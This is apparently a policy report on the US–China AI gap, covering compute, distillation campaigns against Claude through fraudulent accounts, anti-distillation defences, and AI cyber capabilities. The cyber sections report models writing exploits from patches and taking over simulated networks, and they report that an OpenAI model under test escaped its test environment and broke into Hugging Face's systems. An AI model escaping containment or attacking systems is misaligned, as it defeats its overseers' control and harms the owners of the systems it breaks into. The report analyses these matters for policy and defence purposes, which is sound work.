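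Huawei's designs make both shortages worse. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis of the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's competitor to Nvidia's best server. The analysis found that the CloudMatrix needs about twice as much silicon area and memory area for the same performance. The version analyzed still used Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory.

China therefore depends on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but their largest source is renting them in foreign data centres. If that is still true at the end of 2027, rented American chips will supply between 22 and 67 per cent of Chinese compute, a share that American regulators are trying to reduce.

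Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress expects the compute China can use from all sources to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit.) Even under this forecast, which predates the November rule on remote access, the stock would not quite double. For Chinese developers' effective compute to grow 13-fold in the same year, most of the growth would have to come from better methods or from using a larger share of the chips for training.

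Money limits Chinese developers as well. According to Chan, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. 80,000 Hours says the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute around 60 per cent more expensive. These figures imply that Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much compute, and that lower spending accounts for most of the difference. But that probably understates the effect of the controls, because companies also spend less when they cannot buy what they want.

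### Scarcity and invention

DeepSeek's engineers got so much out of so few chips that many people concluded the shortage had helped them. Chinese developers excel at this kind of work, and *The Imitation Trap*, an AI Under Heaven article that is otherwise critical of them, says they lead the world in efficiency research. It cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs by compressing the data it stores about text it has already processed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model.

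Scarce computing power might also help a developer because, as Epoch AI concedes, one with a small training run loses less if a risky idea fails and so can take more risks. Companies with enormous runs may prefer methods they know will work.

But an efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. Suppose DeepSeek finds a way to double its effective compute. If only DeepSeek uses it, the ratio falls from 16 to 8 and the lag shrinks by 3.2 months. If OpenAI adopts it too, the ratio returns to 16 and the lag to 13 months. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can copy them.

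Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers find new methods faster than richer ones. Testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions bring larger gains at larger scale. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most chips. This history suggests that compute helps developers find new methods, but it does not prove it, because those companies also had more researchers and an earlier start.

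DeepSeek's well-known budget figure of about $6 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the company's earlier experiments and the purchase of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates the real cost at closer to $1.6 billion and says DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before the export controls took effect.

The Next Web (2026) bases its case for Chinese efficiency on investment. The United States invests 23 times as much private capital in AI as China, yet in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than 3 per cent on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. That percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. The difference was 39 points, and on this type of scale voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is still a small margin for so much money, but scaling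 laws predict small returns. Even if all the extra investment went into compute, a 23-fold advantage would produce a lead of only about 15 months.

### Talent, electricity and data

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that studies national security, China is strong in the other three inputs but has a large and growing deficit in compute. If talent or energy determined the lead, the two countries ought to be much closer.

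Talent is the most serious of the rival explanations, since China trains so many of the world's best researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more of them now stay there to work. American companies compete for them by paying more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Wang says Chinese researchers also go to the United States because they get much more compute there. The American advantage in talent is therefore partly a result of the advantage in compute.

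The United States' lead in AI may not last. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Stanford University researchers found the flow of AI experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle.

The AI Futures Project argues that better talent would not be enough for China to catch up. It models a developer whose research staff grows a thousandfold, with every new member as good as the best human researchers, and finds that progress speeds up only 25 times because the researchers have to wait for compute. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. This dismisses talent too quickly, because if returns diminish at a steady rate over that range, a fourfold increase in talent would still speed up progress about 1.9 times. The group argues more convincingly that neither country can stay far ahead through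 clever ideas alone, because companies learn each other's methods by hiring each other's staff and reading each other's papers.

Electricity cannot explain the present lead, because China has more of it. According to Fist and colleagues, China generated about as much as the United States in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2025, when it also added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. Heffernan reports that industrial users in Inner Mongolia pay about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour; the American industrial average is 9.64 cents. Yet the United States has about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China about 24. That ratio of 2.3 is well below even the lowest estimate of the compute ratio. Not every data centre runs AI, but the comparison suggests that China is short of good chips for its data centres.

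Electricity supply could still limit the United States later, because chips are of no use to a company that cannot connect them to the grid. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will consume 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. New transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build.

Chinese start-ups seem to lack good data for training frontier models. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and investment, argues that this is the main reason they turn to distillation, whereas developers inside large companies such as Alibaba can use data from the rest of the business. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model produces its own training data by attempting tasks whose results can be checked, so a developer with more compute can generate more data.

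China's advantage is in data from factories. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how Chinese manufacturers collect proprietary data as they put AI to work, and argues that this depends less and less on the newest chips. This data may well give China better industrial robots, even if its general-purpose models stay months behind American ones.

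### Will the advantage compound?

AI models now do part of the work of AI research, and a developer with more chips can run more of them. This could turn a fixed advantage in compute into a growing lead in capability. If AI assistance raised the growth of American effective compute from 13-fold to 20-fold a year while Chinese growth stayed at 13-fold, the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute would rise from 16 to about 25 within a year. The forward-looking lag would lengthen from 13 months to 15 in that year, then by about two months a year, or faster if better models kept speeding up the research.

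There is good evidence that models can do more of the work of AI research. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models now clearly beat humans given the same amount of time at speeding up the training of an AI model. In an open-ended project on AI safety, the models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. Anthropic ran these tests itself. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

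There is much less evidence that this work speeds up progress. Anthropic says its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend in capability, but Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. One unusually strong family of models is also a poor basis for a trend. In April, Epoch AI called the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years.

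Limited compute may also slow the process, since AI researchers need chips for their experiments just as human researchers do. This would hold back Chinese developers more than American ones. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening, but measurements do not yet show this. The lag at the end of 2026 was six or seven months, about the same as the average since 2023.

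## How followers close the gap

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. Chinese developers can read American research, hire people who have worked for American companies, buy training material after its price has fallen, and train their models on the output of American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to keep up with less effort. The argument in Washington is mostly about training on American models' output, known as distillation. The best-known estimate is that distillation accounts for about six and a half months of Chinese progress, but nobody has measured its effect directly.

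### Published ideas and moving researchers

The know-how behind a frontier model is hard to protect because much of it can be stated briefly. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a valuable technique may fit into a single sentence. She adds that researchers carry such techniques in their heads when they change employers.

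Competitors can also work out a method once they know it exists. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several developers built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1.

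*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, estimates how quickly followers' compute needs fall. For each capability level on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the training compute of the models that reached that level over time. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average, halving every two months, and 16-fold at the median. At those rates, a developer seven months behind would need between a fifth and an eleventh of the compute that the leader used.

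These figures are rough because they depend on subjective weights and on an index with the faults described earlier. They also don't separate the effects of better methods, better data and distillation, all of which reduce the compute a follower needs.

### Data and practice environments

Reinforcement learning requires practice environments, such as a software project with tests that show whether the model has fixed a bug. Specialist companies build these environments, and the leading developers pay a premium for the newest. According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same environments and datasets to many more buyers some months later, at much lower prices. If a developer waits and pays, say, a tenth of the original price, it can give its model the same training and spend the savings on something else.

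CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's industry for expert-written data and practice environments as underdeveloped compared with American firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. A strong American model can help make up for this because it can both write and solve practice tasks.

### Open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its competitors can start from the finished model. The American company Cursor did this with Composer 2, a programming model it released in March 2026 and at first presented as its own work. Outside developers found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the software's responses, and Cursor admitted it had built on that model. About a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from Moonshot's training, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

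Because the leading American models are closed, open releases mainly help weaker developers catch up with the best Chinese model. But they also pass on whatever that model's developer learned from American models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has extracted a capability from an American model, other Chinese companies can distil it from that company's model without having to get past any defences.

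### How distillation works

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. Google researchers introduced a version of it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. In the original method, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities.

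Customers of a closed model see only the text, so they have to use a simpler method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. They collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them. The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to write the same answer.

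A student model learns much more from answers that include the teacher model's reasoning. If the teacher answers a mathematics problem with only a three-digit number, the student has just a few tokens to train on and learns the result without learning how to find it. A worked solution may contain thousands of tokens, and the student can reuse many of the steps on other problems.

Distillation also lets a follower skip much of the trial and error in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model early in its training solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts. Its developer has to pay for all 200 to get one correct solution to train on. After training, the model solves such problems most of the time, and a follower can buy a correct solution for the price of one answer. American chips do the calculation, which leaves the follower's own free for other work.

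DeepSeek has demonstrated the effect with its own models. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, R1, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Hindustan Times takes these figures from a study published in July in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. This shows that a weak student can learn a great deal from a strong teacher. It is a poor guide to what Moonshot gains from Claude, because DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's reasoning and its small student had more to learn than a model already close to its teacher would.

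A teacher model can also help without writing answers for the student model to copy. CNAS describes developers using American models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for tasks that a simple program cannot check. For example, a grader has to be very capable to judge whether a model has translated a large piece of software into another programming language without losing any features.

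### The disclosures of 2026

Distillation is ordinary practice when a developer distils its own models or has permission to distil someone else's. CNAS and others call it "adversarial distillation" when a foreign competitor does it at scale through unauthorised access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use model output to build competing models.

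On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies had mostly used resellers that hide their customers' identities. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

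Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic made a further accusation in a June letter to two senators. Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
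| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million (May to July) |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| September | Z.ai | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would double-count. Hindustan Times gives the September total as more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, and Infobae lists seven companies in all. Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection.

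The September report also described new behaviour. Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers then received Claude's answers but thought they came from Kimi. Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using Claude for research on model design and reinforcement learning. Such help would speed up a follower even if it never trained on Claude's answers.

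Other American companies report similar activity. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect its models' output automatically and had evaded its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not name who was responsible. In an alert on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

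The evidence that large-scale distillation takes place is strong, but the counts are less reliable. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher technology policy towards China, warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it presents distillation as a reason to keep chip controls, arguing that a distiller still needs advanced chips to train on what it collects.

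### The reply from China

The Fudan University article accuses the Americans of double standards. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known academic models, were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and nobody called their makers thieves. The article also cites Cursor's use of Kimi and Anthropic's copyright record. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think training on American models is ethically wrong, because the American companies built those models on material they took from the internet for free.

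Some American testimony supports the charge. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that "theft" is the wrong legal term. Copyright does not protect machine-written text without enough human authorship, and a model's ordinary answers are not trade secrets if anyone with an account can obtain them. He thinks the companies have a better legal case against users who give false identities or try to get around a ban.

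Sokhansanj wrote in July that his argument on trade secrets would change if distillers had obtained reasoning that developers keep hidden, but said there was no evidence of this. Anthropic alleged in a September report that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had obtained such reasoning. If so, the trade-secret claim is stronger than he thought. The comparison with Cursor is also weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude.

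The Fudan article also argues that distillation cannot explain Chinese progress, because a model's design and efficiency do not pass from teacher to student. It cites DeepSeek's new attention methods as examples of original Chinese work. Toner agrees that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and warns against basing policy on the assumption that they only copy.

Some Chinese developers have doubts about distillation. Hindustan Times, citing the technology blog LatePost, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use it. He thought distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the frontier but make it hard to get ahead. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which it could withstand because it has other income.

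### How many months distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute translates into a 13-month lead, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of it, according to ChinaTalk. It calibrated the distillation estimate against the limited experimental evidence, such as DeepSeek's work with R1 and its smaller models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly says in Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

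If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the estimated 6.5 months of progress amounts to a fourfold increase (13^(6.5/12) ≈ 4). The Institute's estimate in effect implies that access to American models is worth as much to Chinese developers as four times as many chips. This is possible for skills such as programming, on which the reported campaigns concentrated. It is harder to believe for a model's overall capabilities, and an experiment on small student models cannot show whether it is true. The estimate also depends on the Institute's 16-fold compute ratio. If the lower ratios in the previous section are right, much less is left for distillation to explain.

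ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because it includes cheaper data, leaked ideas and stolen secrets. But the effects of these channels overlap with those of distillation, and the Institute's method cannot separate them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helps build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that distillation matters so much. After the February disclosure, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That could noticeably improve the later stages of training, since one of the main fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

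Lambert's main objection is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which another model's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts. He adds that fitting a teacher's output into a training programme is itself a research problem, and that researchers have often seen it make the student worse. He does not think distillation is crucial to the later training of Chinese models, or that anyone can easily measure its effect in months.

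Part of this is out of date. By July, DeepSeek was making about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in the whole February report. Multiplying 180 million exchanges by the lengths Lambert assumed gives 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens, though many of the exchanges may have been much shorter. Sokhansanj's observation that DeepSeek distilled the least and still had one of China's best models is also based on the February figures.

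The argument about reinforcement learning has held up better, but distillation is still useful. CNAS explains that a student model trained on good examples can solve more of the practice problems from the start of reinforcement learning, so it learns more from each round of its own attempts. A developer without the chips for reinforcement learning therefore gains less from distillation.

A direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of a current frontier model, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing benchmark scores does not help much either. Chinese models do best in programming and science, which are easy to distil, but this could also be because their developers put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

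CNAS argues that such capable companies would not run these campaigns unless they paid off. That is reasonable, but buying answers costs far less than buying chips, so even a small benefit could justify the campaigns. Zhang's admission about ByteDance is more informative, because the company has money and talent and still lost ground without distillation, though this is one company's account of itself. The evidence best fits Toner's conclusion that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese developers stay close. The 6.5-month figure is better treated as an upper estimate than as a measurement.

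### Defences

American developers have tried to limit what others can learn by distilling their models and to make distillation easier to detect. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. OpenAI says its testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as distillation attempts.

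Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, October 2026). It expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards, and Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

If exchanges fell in proportion from the September total of 180 million, a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million, but a 90 per cent cut would leave 18 million, more than the February total that caused so much alarm. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. Some customers use Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which promises not to share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. CNAS says a distiller who spreads requests over several such services shows each company only a small part of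 the campaign.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection against distillation in programming. A model that repairs software has to send the customer the code and the instructions to run, and a distiller can train on those and check the results with ordinary tests. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically.

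A developer could stop most distillation by withdrawing its model from general sale. Lambert thinks no leading company will do this soon, because selling other software makers access to its models is too important a business. Stricter identity checks could also lose a developer some customers, though fewer. Toner expects many anti-distillation measures to flag legitimate customers by mistake.

### Government policy

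In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum calls for the government and companies to share information and develop common defences, and says officials will explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. It also describes legitimate distillation as a vital part of producing open models.

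According to the Fudan article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information on distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Legal constraints limit what competitors can tell each other. Sokhansanj recommends an antitrust exemption so that they can share more, and a government study of how much distillation contributes.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 22 April. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish entities that extract capabilities from American models. It would fill a gap in existing export controls, which do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The State Department also instructed American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

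The Just Security article argues that distillers now expect a large benefit with almost no downside, and that the executive branch could act against them without a new law. It proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then imposing targeted sanctions on the people and resellers involved, and finally blocking the companies from the American financial system if they continue.

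Z.ai's case suggests that listing alone would achieve little. BIS listed the company in January 2025, yet in mid-2026 Anthropic accused it of millions of exchanges. A company that uses false accounts to evade one ban will probably try to evade another. Sanctions on the resellers might do more, but new resellers could replace them, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

### Theft of weights and methods

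A thief who obtained a model's weights would get all of its abilities at once, whereas distillation only helps a developer train its own model. A foreign state with the necessary chips could also run and alter the stolen model without the original developer's knowledge. The weights of a leading model take up perhaps several terabytes, which Toner says makes them difficult but not impossible to steal.

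The known thefts she lists involved other secrets. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information on how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers. Much of that material could probably help another developer train a model.

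Outside assessments have rated the companies' security as poor, though they predate the latest models. According to Toner's summary, a 2024 RAND study found that developers could fix many weaknesses immediately, but that protection against more sophisticated attackers would need large investments over a longer period. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that some experts are more pessimistic. They believe that commercial security products cannot currently defend any internet-connected system against a determined state.

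According to the same article, unreleased models are the most valuable target for theft. A distiller has to wait until a model is released, but a spy could steal one that its developer is still testing or is keeping for its own research. A state with enough chips to run the stolen model could then use it before American customers could.

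## What a lead is worth in cyber attack and defence

A country with a better model can find software flaws before its rivals do, then fix or exploit them. Recent American models have made it much faster to find flaws and turn them into attacks, but organisations still take days to years to install fixes. The lead is therefore worth most in defending software that updates quickly, such as browsers, and in attacking networks that are hard to break into. It matters less for ordinary intrusions, which weaker and cheaper models can already carry out.

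### From a flaw to a repair or an attack

A defender who finds a vulnerability reports it to the software's maker. The maker confirms it, then writes, tests and publishes a repair, called a patch, which every user then has to install. An attacker who finds the same vulnerability writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, but still has to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

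A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, so no patch exists. A government can save zero-days for valuable targets. An N-day is a flaw with a public patch that some users have not yet installed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic researchers, attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days.

A published patch helps attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out what the change was meant to prevent. This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

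Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly a model could turn security patches into working exploits. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages. It wrote working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. Mozilla publishes patches in Firefox's source code before it sends them to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. The researchers also tested 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

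The Firefox test did not use the whole browser, and the Windows exploits only work for someone who already has access to the machine. Even so, the results greatly reduce the time a user has to install a patch. A user is exposed for this long:

exposure = time to install the patch − time to write an exploit

A company is safe from an exploit if it installs the patch before attackers have written the exploit. Microsoft's managed update service, which is fairly fast, forces a restart 11 days after a patch is released. A company on that schedule is safe if attackers need 59 days to write an exploit, but it is exposed for ten days if they need only one.

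Installing patches is the slowest step and the one AI has changed least. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to do it. Schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems that no longer get patches. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks on power plants and water systems, which operators often have not updated in years because an update may not work with other equipment or may set off a chain of failures.

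### What defenders found with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99 per cent of them had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could not verify most of the claim.

The best public record comes from Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 security flaws, which the browser's engineers fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. They rated 180 of these high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 required unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were minor. Some of the flaws they fixed this spring had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

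Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the increase. Outside researchers reported 41 of the flaws, and Mozilla found some of the others with older models or conventional methods. The monthly total had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, when Mozilla's engineers were working with Claude Opus 4.6. They had also built software that made a model check each suspected flaw by running code, which eliminated most of the false alarms that had made earlier AI bug reports a nuisance. When Mythos Preview became available to them, they could use it in this system immediately.

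A flaw rated high severity may not be enough for an attack. Mozilla does not usually write an exploit to find out, and a single flaw rarely compromises Firefox because the browser has several layers of protection. After security researchers broke out of one layer several times by the same method, Mozilla redesigned the browser to rule out that method instead of repairing each flaw separately. The new design blocked many attempts to break out the same way that were recorded in Mozilla's logs of the AI searches. A design change can therefore protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

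More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Firefox is an easy case, because one organisation maintains it and it downloads updates automatically. A small volunteer project could receive as many reports and have nobody to deal with them.

### Tests of complete attacks

Britain's AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

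AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the simulated network had weak security and no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each of its shorter tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

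These doubling times help to show what a lead in months is worth. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower can. A six-month lead means tasks 1.7 times as long if d is eight months, and 2.4 times as long if d is 4.7 months.

The doubling times are uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completes all six every time, so they are no longer hard enough to measure the best models. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

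The newest American models have solved a harder test. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models available in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

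AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better tools or human guidance might well improve them. But the test was easier than AISI had intended, because a configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. It was also easier than a real attack, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and no security team was watching. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

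Some evidence also comes from a real network. In July, an OpenAI model under test found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as the point at which AI completed a whole attack outside a simulation. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, wants the government to invest more in AI for cyber attack and defence.

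Chinese models do worse, though not on every measure. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The difference was much larger in writing exploits. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the best American models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

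### What the first holder gains

The owner of the best model can search important software first and get its flaws fixed before a rival has a model that can find them. AISI calls this interval "preparation time". It was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but it is much too short for a water company that has not updated its systems in years.

The rival also loses some of the zero-days it has stored. Suppose it holds 50 in a popular browser, and the new model finds 40 per cent of all the browser's flaws. If the stored flaws are typical, about 20 of them stop working once users install the patches. The real number could be higher or lower, because a model may be better at finding some kinds of flaw than others.

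The first holder's intelligence services lose exploitable flaws in the same way. A patch for Firefox protects Chinese users as well as American ones, so an American agency that had been using the flaw to spy on someone in Beijing would lose that access. The agency may be unable to prevent this, because the companies that run the searches report what they find to the software's makers. Governments keep secret how many such flaws they hold, so outsiders cannot tell which side loses more.

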